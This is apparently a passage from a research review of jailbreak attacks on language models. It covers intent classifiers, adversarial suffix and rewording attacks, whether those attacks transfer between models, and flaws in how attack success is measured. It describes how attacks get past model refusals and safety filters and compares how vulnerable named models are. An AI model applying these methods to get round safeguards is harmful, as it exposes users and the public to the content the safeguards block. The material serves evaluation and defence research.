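The DeepSeek result is also evidence of ignored intent. Without a defence, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave harmful replies to between 15% and 53% of the attack prompts, depending on the disguise. The same model with reasoning switched on rewrote those prompts, and it stated the harmful aim plainly enough for smaller models to recognise it. Rewriting should help less when the prompt doesn't reveal an aim, because the rewriter is told not to add one.

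### Training a classifier on intent

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to state a user's intent before deciding whether the request is harmful. People wrote short descriptions of the intent behind 1,275 difficult prompts and labelled each prompt as safe or harmful. The best classifier, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded both a correct label and a faithful description.

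It reached an average F1 of 0.836 on five test sets, compared with 0.818 for a version rewarded only for correct labels and output format, and 0.815 for GPT-5.4 without extra training. Both trained versions had to write down an intent, so the difference between them comes from rewarding the intent's content and, to a small extent, its length. F1 rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words, but fell on two of the other sets.

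Prompting for intent helped less than training on it. On separate validation data, asking Llama-3.1-8B to state the intent, without training it to do so, raised F1 from 0.631 to 0.670. F1 was 0.668 after training the model to give only a label, and 0.750 after training it to give both an intent and a label.

The errors show that a classifier can misidentify the intent of a prompt, or identify it correctly and still misjudge it. When the classifier trained by ordinary fine-tuning missed a harmful prompt, its description often repeated the attacker's cover story, which is consistent with the diversion explanation. But on some harmless prompts, it described the intent correctly and still labelled the prompt harmful, apparently because of an alarming word. On one test set, the classifier trained by reinforcement learning correctly passed 71 harmless prompts that the first classifier had flagged.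 For six of those prompts, the two classifiers' descriptions of the intent shared more than half their words, despite the opposite labels.

The labels are part of the difficulty. Human annotators agreed only moderately about which prompts were harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers chose borderline prompts, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests.

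### Does asking reveal a judgement or create one?

A model that correctly judges the intent of a disguised request may do so only because someone asked it to. Similarly, a person who can count the words in a sentence when asked may not have counted them while reading it.

Ding, Kuang and colleagues found that jailbreak text moved a model's activation at the last token towards the activations of harmless requests, and that adding an instruction to check for harm moved it back. This fits the idea that the instruction makes the model judge the request. But the instruction mentions harm, which might shift the activation for any prompt in the same direction, and the researchers describe the shift only for jailbreak prompts.

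They also deleted words one at a time, as Lin and colleagues did, and listed the 15 words whose removal changed the output most. The list included 16% of the words in the original harmful request when Gemma-2-9B or Qwen2.5-7B answered normally, and 33% when the model also had to check for harm. How much the harmful words affect the output therefore depends on the task.

Lin and colleagues' measurements also rely on asking the model about intent, using the unfinished sentence "This intent is". Their results may therefore describe how a model responds to that question, which could differ from how it processes the same request when it only has to answer it.

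A question about harm might also make a model more suspicious without helping it to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects in 13 models. If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and $F$ is the share of safe ones it refuses, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

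The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means the model distinguishes the two kinds of request better, and a lower $c$ means it refuses more readily.

Changing the developer's instructions had a much larger and more consistent effect on $c$ than on $d'$. $c$ averaged 0.553 with instructions that encouraged answering and 0.302 with instructions that encouraged refusal. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, that change would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. The study used requests without jailbreak text, so a judging instruction might improve $d'$ more on requests that disguise their intent.

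Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SDGO*, used reinforcement learning to reward a model for replying safely to requests that the model itself judged harmful, and to penalise it for answering them harmfully. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 0%, and the share of prompts on which the model's judgement and its answer disagreed fell from 68% to 1%.

The model's judgements therefore contain enough information to teach it when to refuse. The model need not have been making these judgements already during ordinary replies, since a good external judge could provide the same reward. Fine-tuning on safe replies from another model reduced attack success to 6%, and the tests used the same four attacks as the reinforcement learning.

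The reply-inversion experiment by Zhao, Huang and colleagues is still the best evidence that the judgement exists before the model is asked for it. They derived their harmfulness direction from ordinary requests that included no question about harm, yet adding it changed the model's answer when they asked whether a request was harmful. So for undisguised requests, an explicit judgement seems to draw on a signal that is present without the question. The experiment doesn't show whether the same is true during a jailbreak.

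## Tests of transfer between models

If a jailbreak works through a diversion that depends on one model's parameters, the same prompt should usually fail on other models. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by creating prompts using open models and trying them on models not used to create them. Reported success rates range from zero to 100%, and much of that variation comes from which model was targeted and how researchers counted successes.

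### From universal suffixes to inconsistent ones

Zou and colleagues searched for suffixes that worked on many requests and on several versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models. They then tried the suffixes on commercial chatbots. The suffixes succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 66% of requests to Google's PaLM 2 and 2.1% of requests to Claude, which never produced the harmful behaviour without a suffix.

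These results don't rule out a diversion fitted to particular models. A search for a prompt that works on several models at once is less able to fit the prompt to any one of them. Vicuna was also trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which Zou and colleagues suggest may be one reason for the high success rates on OpenAI's models.

A year later, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same kinds of source models and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. They made three suffixes for each combination of source models. Because AdvBench is repetitive (25 of its requests mention a bomb), they took 25 requests from a more varied subset. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the replies, and the researchers reported how much each suffix raised the attack success rate (ASR):

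$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

The subtraction keeps requests that a model answers anyway from counting as successes. Setting negative values to zero favours the attack, because it keeps chance increases but removes chance decreases. So does testing on the requests used in the search. Even so, the average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B. Some suffixes did work on MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B.

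The three families that resisted best (Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling) were the only ones whose safety training used preferences between replies. Meade and colleagues therefore made new suffixes on six models from these families, separately and in pairs. No suffix made on other models worked on either Llama 2 model. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat failed on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and vice versa.

Some of these failures aren't evidence about whether a diversion transfers to another model, because the suffixes barely worked on the models they were made on. Suffixes made on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful replies by only 4 percentage points on average. Of three suffixes made on the two Llama 2 models together, two got no harmful replies from either. The suffixes made on Vicuna are a better test, because Vicuna is easy to attack. In the 2023 experiments, the search got harmful behaviour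 from it for 99 of 100 requests.

Meade and colleagues don't regard their results as contradicting the earlier ones. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They accept that suffixes that work on most other models may exist, but dispute that the method reliably finds them.

### The same attacks on six targets

Lin and colleagues used GCG and PAIR to generate attacks against Llama-2-7B-Chat alone, then tested them on six other models. They compared these attacks with their own, which rewords the request so that perceived importance is spread more evenly across its words. The table gives the results on AdvBench. The success rate is the share of replies without a stock refusal phrase, and the number after it is the average harm score GPT-3.5 gave the replies, on a scale of 1 to 5.

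| Target | GCG | PAIR | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 1.4% (1.05) | 56.2% (1.52) | 100% (3.87) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% (1.05) | 67.3% (2.42) | 100% (4.30) |
| Vicuna-13B | 92.3% (3.23) | 79.6% (1.89) | 99.8% (4.63) |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% (3.24) | 81.8% (2.29) | 100% (4.01) |
| GPT-4 | 27.2% (1.80) | 85.6% (2.16) | 97.7% (2.53) |
| o1-preview | 43.3% (1.53) | 72.1% (1.77) | 93.1% (2.50) |

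GCG suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never worked on Llama-2-13B-Chat but worked on Vicuna-13B for 92% of requests. This version of Vicuna is built on the same base model as Llama-2-13B-Chat, so the two differ mainly in their later training. The result suggests that Vicuna-13B is easier to jailbreak, since suffixes narrowly fitted to Llama-2-7B-Chat should have failed on both models.

Lin and colleagues don't report how often the targets answer the same requests without an attack. Meade and colleagues' results are a rough guide for Vicuna, although they used the 7B version and a different judge. Without a suffix, Vicuna-7B gave harmful replies to 8% of AdvBench requests, so Vicuna-13B would probably not have answered most of the 92% without the attack. The rate for Vicuna-7B was 35% on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 requests that Lin and colleagues also used. Neither study reports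 how Vicuna responds when random text of the same length replaces the suffix, so the effect may not require a carefully fitted suffix.

An attack's success rate can depend as much on the choice of requests as on the choice of model. Against GPT-4, GCG's success rate was 27% on AdvBench and 87% on MaliciousInstruct, but the average harm score on MaliciousInstruct was only 2.27. GPT-4 may have given safe answers to many of the MaliciousInstruct requests even without the suffix. Measuring the rate without an attack would have tested this.

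The 1.4% also comes from a weaker form of GCG. To keep the comparison simple, Lin and colleagues used one source model instead of several. With the settings recommended by GCG's inventors, they report success rates of 32% on Llama 2 and 47% on GPT-4. Adding source models made the attack work more widely, which is good evidence that a suffix made on one model is partly fitted to that model.

### Strong and weak models

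In an appendix, Lin and colleagues also tested transfer in the opposite direction. On MaliciousInstruct, GCG suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded 96% of the time on Vicuna-13B, while those made on Vicuna-13B never succeeded on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The similarity between two models is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain a gap of 96 points. A difference in resistance can, because an attack strong enough for the better-defended model may easily work on the weaker one, while an attack that only just works on the weaker model fails on the stronger. Fitting could still contribute to the failures on Llama 2, but it can't fully explain them.

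How often a model refuses plain harmful requests is a poor guide to how well it resists adversarial suffixes. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat to see whether it would inherit that model's robustness. Across five sets of unsafe requests, it gave harmful replies only 0.2% of the time, compared with 0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Yet they found that models aligned by fine-tuning alone were much more vulnerable to suffixes than models trained on preferences. Finding suffixes that worked on them took fewer search steps, and suffixes made for other models transferred to them more easily.

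The two groups of models also came from different developers with different data and budgets, so the training method may not be the only cause. The comparison still matters for the diversion claim, because if a model refuses nearly every plain request but complies when given a suffix developed on another model, its learned refusals must depend more on how the request looks or be easier for other text to override.

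### Measuring transfer

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak research from May 2026, compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys. Twenty of them evaluated attacks by success rate alone, and only three covered transfer. The review proposes two further measures. One is the transfer ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attack's success rate on the source model and $\eta$ is its success rate on the target. An attack that works 90% of the time on its source and 9% on its target has a ratio $\eta/\alpha$ of 0.1, while one that works 9% of the time on both has a ratio of 1. Measuring only the target would not distinguish these two attacks.

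Lin and colleagues give no success rate for GCG on the source model, so the ratio can't be calculated. They limited GCG to 500 steps and report that it used an average of 495 queries. If those queries went to the source model, most searches ran almost to the limit, and many suffixes may never have worked there. If they went to the target, GCG had hundreds of tries at most requests and still failed on 98.6% of them.

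The other measure, the concentration index, describes how unevenly an attack's success is spread over several models. Add up the attack's success rates on all $N$ models, and let $s_i$ be the share of that total that comes from model $i$. The index is then

$$C = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots + s_N^2$$

With six models, the index is 0.17 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The AdvBench rates in the table above give 0.30 for GCG and 0.17 for PAIR. GCG's value is about what an attack would get if it worked equally well on three or four of the models and never on the others.

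The concentration index doesn't reflect an attack's overall success rate, so an attack that works 1% of the time on every model scores the same as one that always works. Neither measure subtracts the rate at which a target answers the requests without an attack. If a target already answers a fifth of them, an attack that does nothing will seem to transfer to it somewhat.

### What counts as a success

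The rewording attack succeeded on 97.7% of requests with GPT-4 when any reply without refusal phrases counted as a success. The rate was 63.6% when GPT-4 also had to judge the reply harmful. The average harm score was 2.53.

On the scale behind that score, 1 is a refusal and 2 is cautious, general information. A reply scores 3 if the model engages with the request without proper care but writes nothing glaringly inappropriate, 4 if it contains prohibited content but doesn't fully do what the user asked, and 5 if it does. If a share $f$ of the replies scored at least 4 and the rest scored at least 1, the average must be at least

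$$4f + (1 - f) = 1 + 3f$$

An average of 2.53 therefore means that at most 51% of GPT-4's replies scored 4 or 5, and the true share could be much lower. In one published example of a success, GPT-4 was asked for fake news that would cause panic and replied with a story about a mysterious signal from space.

The gap is wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack's success rate was 79% when measured by matching refusal phrases, but the average harm score was 1.74, so at most a quarter of the replies could have scored 4 or more. Phrase matching counts a refusal as a success if its wording isn't on the list.

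PAIR's success rate stayed between 50% and about 90% on every target, so Lin and colleagues describe it as less sensitive than GCG to a change of model. They suggest that its readable prompts apply to more models. But its average harm score on Llama-2-13B-Chat was 1.52, so by the same calculation, at most 17% of the replies there scored 4 or 5. PAIR's steady success rate may often reflect replies that were neither refusals nor harmful.

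The rewording attack's results are more convincing on open models. Its average score of 4.63 on Vicuna-13B means that at least 81% of the replies scored 4 or 5. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, its average of 3.87 means that at least 43% did. These bounds depend on scores from GPT-3.5, an older model that may incorrectly score replies that mix harmful content with warnings.

To check an automated judge, Xu, Hu and colleagues measure the absolute difference between its success rate and the rate from human raters. This would reveal a judge that is too lenient overall, but it could miss errors that cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepts ten replies and wrongly rejects ten others, the two rates are equal even though the judge is wrong about twenty replies. The direction of the errors also matters for transfer, since a judge that is lenient about one model's style and strict about another's could make two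 equally vulnerable targets look different.

### Several tries at the target

In the strictest test of transfer, researchers finish developing the prompt on the source model and send it to the target once. Lin and colleagues instead allowed their rewording attack up to 20 rounds on most targets and 50 on OpenAI's models. The attack needed an average of 2.9 queries with Llama-2-13B-Chat.

When Llama-2-13B-Chat was queried only once, in a test reported in an appendix, the success rate fell from 100% to 72.7% and the average harm score from 3.87 to 3.05. If every further try had the same chance of success, three tries would give a success rate of 98%. So by the phrase-matching measure, most of the 100% success rate is transfer in the strict sense, and the rest comes from repeated tries.

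They report no single-query rate for GPT-4 or o1-preview, where it would matter most. With 50 independent tries, an attack that works only 7.3% of the time would succeed on 97.7% of requests. Real tries aren't independent, because some requests are harder than others, and the attack may well have worked much more often than 7.3% of the time on the first try. But readers can't tell from the published figure whether the prompt transfers well or transfers poorly and succeeds because it gets many tries.

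The 63.6% from the stricter measure has a similar problem. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge during the search, so the attack could continue until GPT-4 called a reply harmful. The figure therefore doesn't measure how many of the replies counted in the 97.7% were harmful. The rate would probably have been lower if an independent judge had assessed only the first reply without a refusal phrase.

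Tan and colleagues found much lower success rates for this attack, which suggests that removing the queries and changing the judge can together have a very large effect. They also used different targets, so their result doesn't show which change mattered more.

### The rate without an attack

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Cui, Li and colleagues tested an attack that adds the same image to any harmful text request. They made the image using Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images, and tried it on other models. Unlike most transfer studies, theirs reports how often each target model gave a harmful answer without an attack.

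| Target | Requests | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | SafeBench | 80.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SafeBench | 14.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AdvBench | 0% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | mixed | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | mixed | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | mixed | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | mixed | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | mixed | 30.0% | 20.0% |

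The highest rate in the table, 88% on LLaVA, mostly reflects that model's weak defenses. The attack had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5-VL, though the final rate there is lower. On five open targets other than the source model, average success rose from 6% to 52% on AdvBench and from 41% to 71% on SafeBench, so the attack transferred between small open models.

The attack barely raised the rate on GPT-5. All the rates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are even percentages, which suggests a set of 50 requests. The increase on GPT-5 would then be one extra request, and the fall on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be five fewer. Someone who saw only the rates with the attack could wrongly conclude that it worked on about a quarter of requests to GPT-5 and a fifth of those to Claude.

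The high rates without an attack also need careful interpretation, because Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their main tests on commercial models, partly so that providers wouldn't block them. A model may reasonably answer some of the milder requests that remain.

An older image attack in the same comparison was clearly overfitted to its source model. It succeeded on 98% of SafeBench requests with that model but averaged only 20% on the five other open models, about half the rate without any attack. The added material may have lowered the rate by confusing those models or making them more likely to refuse. Cui and colleagues say that earlier image attacks overfit to their source model, and this result supports them. It is weaker evidence about text suffixes, because a search can adjust an image much more finely than a string of words.

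Transfer doesn't always depend on the image, because the attack also changes the wording of the request. On LLaVA, the changed text alone succeeded on 91% of AdvBench requests, compared with 93% with the image. On Qwen2.5-VL, the text alone succeeded 0.4% of the time, so the image mattered a great deal there.

Cui and colleagues attribute the weak results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to size. In their tests on Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger source or a smaller target, and both commercial models are far larger than a source with 7 billion parameters. Their experiment compared only two source sizes and three target sizes, the largest with 32 billion parameters. Newer safety training or filters around the models could also explain the weak results.

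### Results from late 2026

In November 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *JailBound*, reported tests that included three larger commercial models. They started with 169 attack prompts in ordinary language, covering many kinds of harm and disguise. Using Qwen2.5-14B, they tuned one version of each prompt for the highest success on that model and another for sensitivity, meaning that small changes to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. They then sent the finished prompts to other models without further tuning.

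| Target | Before tuning | Tuned for success | Tuned for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 16.1% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 23.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not reported | 28.9% | 43.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 34.1% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8% | 31.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.1% | 35.7% | 53.1% |
| Yi-6B | 33.8% | 48.1% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.4% | 52.7% | 68.5% |

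The averages of the two versions range from 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 60.6% on Qwen3.5-9B. All three commercial models resisted better than any open model in the table.

On the open models, tuning raised average success by about 20 to 25 points over the untuned prompts in the first column, so something learned on Qwen2.5-14B did carry over to other families. The table has no untuned results for the commercial models, so it doesn't show how much tuning added there. The untuned prompts already disguised requests in ordinary language and worked on 19% to 35% of requests with these open models, so the 20.8% success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could come entirely from that disguise. It could also include requests that Claude would have answered without any disguise.

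Prompts tuned for success worked 72% of the time on the source model, Qwen2.5-14B, and those tuned for sensitivity worked 48% of the time, although another test in the same paper found a smaller gap. On every target, the prompts tuned for sensitivity worked more often. Their transfer ratio was 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.42 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.22 and 0.74 for the prompts tuned for success. A ratio above 1 means that the attack worked better on the target than on the model it was tuned on.

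This reversal is what overfitting would produce. Prompts tuned only for success on one model depended more on that model and lost more of their effectiveness on other models. The result supports Lin and colleagues' view that attacks can become fitted to their source model, but it includes no measurement of attention or perceived importance, and a prompt can be fitted to one model's refusals without diverting that model.

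Wu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that size alone protects a model. Their direct attacks on Qwen2.5 models succeeded 38% of the time against the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 20% with 1.5 billion, 72% with 14 billion and 26% with 32 billion. These are not transfer rates, but they show that resistance did not rise steadily with model size.

The judge in these tests was given only the reply, so it could assess whether the text was unsafe but not whether it answered the original request. A second judge gave similar rates on the source model, which makes a large error less likely there. This agreement doesn't show how either judge scores the commercial models' replies, which may combine partial help with warnings.

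### Why closed services are hard to interpret

Besides running the model, the company behind a commercial chatbot may add its own instructions to each conversation, screen the user's message and check the reply before the user sees it. Meade and colleagues gave this as a reason for not drawing conclusions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added that OpenAI may have patched the models against known suffixes. This was plausible because Zou and colleagues had shared their early results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

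Lin and colleagues tested their rewording attack on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and it succeeded on every AdvBench request. When they added Llama Guard 3 as a filter, the success rate fell to 11%. It rose to 61% when they adapted the attack to the filter. To someone who didn't know about the filter, the filtered system would have looked like a different model to which the attack doesn't transfer.

Such filters protect some of the models that researchers most want to test. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 with separate classifiers, so a request may be blocked by a classifier rather than refused by the model.

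Failures on closed services are much less informative than successes. A harmful answer shows that the prompt got past every safeguard, including the model's own refusal training. A failure may mean that the model detected the harmful words again, as Lin and colleagues propose, or equally that a classifier stopped the message before the model responded. Wu and colleagues list filtering, model size and differences in safety training as possible reasons for the lower rates on commercial models, but say their experiments don't separate these factors. To separate them, a developer would have to run the same prompts with the filters switched off, or at least record which part of the system blocked each one.

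The newest commercial models in these transfer tests are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, and their developers have since released later generations. Xu, Hu and colleagues' May 2026 evaluation used even older models, the most recent of which include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. The fall from 84% on OpenAI's models in 2023 to a gain of 2 points on GPT-5 is weak evidence of better defences, because the two figures come from different attacks, requests and judges, and only the second subtracts the requests the model would have answered without the attack.

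## What predicts whether an attack transfers

Lin and colleagues attribute failed transfer to overfitting to the source model. If they are right, tuning an attack further on the source model should improve it little on other models and may even make it less effective there. A rival explanation is that attacks exploit a weakness that several models share. In that case, an attack that works very well on one model should also be more likely to work on similar ones.

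### Models that group the same prompts together

Angell and colleagues tested the idea of a shared weakness on 20 open chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Every model received the same 10,329 attack prompts, which combined 33 kinds of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests, and gave ten replies to each. A judge scored each reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). A prompt's strength on a model is its average score over the ten replies, and the prompt counts as a success if at least one reply scores 0.5 or higher.

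They measured the similarity of two models using only harmless prompts. Each model read 10,000 ordinary instructions, and the researchers recorded its activation at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. For each instruction they found the 100 others with the closest activations, called its nearest neighbours. If $G_A$ is the set of all links from an instruction to its neighbours in model A, and $G_B$ is the same for model B, the similarity is

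$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}$$

This is the number of links that both models have, divided by the number that at least one has. The links below are from a hypothetical example with five instructions and one neighbour each.

| Instruction | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Bake a cake | Bake a cake |
| Bake a cake | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Sort a Python list | Write a Python loop | Write a Python loop |
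| Write a Python loop | Sort a Python list | Sort a Python list |
| Write a birthday poem | Bake a cake | Write a Python loop |

The two models share four of their six distinct links, so the similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. They differ only on the poem, which is near the cake in model A and near the other writing task in model B. The measure depends only on which activations are close together, so it can compare models whose vectors have different lengths.

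Angell and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on a source model predicted its success on a target model. They did this for all 380 combinations of source and target among 20 models, then averaged the two directions for each pair. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer by this measure. Some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity can't be the only factor. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, transfer rose more steadily with similarity.

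Averaging the two directions for each pair of models leaves 190 distinct results. The trend among the larger models rests on 15 of these, because only six models are that large. Three of those six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. AUROC measures ranking, not how often attacks work. If a target answered only ten of the 10,329 prompts, and those ten were the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be perfect even though almost every attack had failed.

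The prompts came from an existing collection, and nobody had tuned them on the source model in each pair. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether models share weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about the overfitting that Lin and colleagues describe.

### Making a model more like its target

Similar models often come from the same developer, so similar safety training could explain why the same attacks work on them. To test whether similarity itself matters, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make one model (the student) imitate another (the teacher). The student learned from the teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, and the teacher never received a harmful request. To preserve its safety training, the student also trained on its own refusals of harmful requests.

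They did this with three pairs of models, each from two different families. Similarity rose most when Qwen2.5-14B learned from Gemma-2-27B, from 0.28 to 0.42. The two models had shared about 44 of each instruction's 100 neighbours and now shared about 59. Similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs.

In all three pairs, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher after distillation. This was true of both the existing collection and GCG suffixes made on the students. The GCG result is more relevant to Lin and colleagues' account, but overfitting predicts it too, because a suffix fitted to a student that imitates the teacher should also fit the teacher better.

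The experiment is better evidence than the correlation because Angell and colleagues changed the similarity themselves. But the training also changed other things. The added refusals may have made the student harder to jailbreak, so that only more powerful prompts still counted as strong, and those would do better on any model. The researchers tested each student only against its own teacher. Trying the same prompts on an unrelated third model would have shown whether the improvement was specific to the teacher. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a somewhat different course. The researchers suggest the two differed because they measured similarity at only one layer.

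### Identical training, different weaknesses

Models trained in the same way can have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started with 75 one-billion-parameter models without safety training. These came from 25 sets of training data, with three training runs on each set that differed only in the random seed, which determines a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

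Every model answered each of 3,212 attack prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt. The last column below gives the chance that if one model fails to refuse a prompt at least 90% of the time, the other does too.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable attack also reliable on the other |
|---|---|---|
| The original training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
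| Only the data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Sharing a training run mattered much more than sharing training data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs from the same run, compared with 27% of pairs from different runs on the same data. When the researchers repeated a run with the same seed on their own hardware, the new models were only slightly more similar to the originals (0.844) than models trained with a different seed were.

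The prompts came from public test sets, so they weren't optimized against any of these models. A jailbreak can therefore work on one model and fail on a nearly identical one without any overfitting. If a prompt is chosen from many because it works best on the source model, it will probably work less well on other models, because the source has weaknesses they don't share.

Even models trained on different data agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.779. Some of this agreement arises because certain templates work on nearly every model and certain requests are easy to get answered. On a subset of prompts where the researchers could remove both effects, the gap between pairs of models from the same run and pairs from different runs on the same data grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

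The models are tiny by current standards, and the automated judge missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 53%, which the researchers corrected to 28% after checking them. Human labels for four of the models showed a similar gap between shared and separate runs, so the judge's errors are unlikely to have caused the gap.

Tan and colleagues found a related pattern in larger models. GCG suffixes made on a released chat model transferred better to its fine-tuned versions than suffixes made on unrelated models did. This fits both explanations, because fine-tuning leaves a model's parameters and representations close to the original's.

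They also trained probes on the source model's activations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version that the probe had not seen. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy reached about 75% in the deeper layers. Always predicting failure might have done as well, because only 24% of GCG attacks made on this model transferred in their main tests. If the probe's test set was similar, that guess would have been right 76% of the time. But accuracy improved with depth, which suggests that the probes learned something from the activations.

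### How far a suffix moves the model from refusal

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) compared individual suffixes instead of whole models. The researchers made 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. They call this transfer within a model, which this report calls universality. They tested transfer between models on one pair, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B, in both directions.

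They looked for properties that predict success, using the refusal direction $v$. If $a$ is the activation for a plain request and $a'$ is the activation once the suffix is added, the three properties are

$$\text{refusal connectivity} = \langle a, v \rangle, \qquad \text{suffix push} = \langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift} = \lVert (a' - a)_{\perp v} \rVert$$

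Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the plain request activates the refusal direction, $v$. Suffix push is how much of that activation the suffix removes. Orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation vector at right angles to the refusal direction ($\perp v$). For example, suppose $v$ is (1, 0), the activation vector for the plain request is (5, 1), and the vector with the suffix added is (2, 5). The refusal connectivity is then 5, the suffix push is 3 and the orthogonal shift is 4.

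The researchers put all three properties into a logistic regression, which estimates how each one changes the odds of success while the others stay the same. A coefficient of 1 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the property multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and a negative coefficient means that an increase lowers the odds. Asterisks mark results that chance could easily explain.

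| | Qwen | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen | Qwen to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18* | −1.26 | −1.64* |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99* |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59* |
| Variation explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% | 4% |

In every model, a larger push was associated with a higher chance of success within that model. Each additional standard deviation of push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by 37 on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, which was positive on some models and negative on others. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the same increase in push multiplied the odds by almost 4. Too few attacks transferred from Qwen to Llama 3.2 to estimate the effect.

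A suffix made for one request was slightly more likely to work on another request with a similar meaning. But similarity of meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation in whether a suffix worked in any of the four models, so the suffixes' success had little to do with the topic of the request.

The push is such a good predictor partly because Ball and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, just before the model replies. A large push at that point nearly amounts to the model no longer being about to refuse. Measuring the push on a model also requires running the suffix on that model. Forecasting transfer would require knowing that a large push on the source model usually means a large push on the target, and the study does not report that comparison.

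Direct interventions had small effects. When the researchers made the search on Llama 3.2 favour a larger push, the success rate across requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but it fell below 1.4% when the preference was too strong. They also reworded requests to change how strongly the requests activated the refusal direction. Attacks succeeded less often when activation was stronger, as expected, but the correlation was only −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

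Measuring a suffix's push away from refusal doesn't show whether the suffix hid the intent of the request or suppressed refusal directly. The earlier measurements of the refusal signal have the same limitation.

### Needless demands in the search

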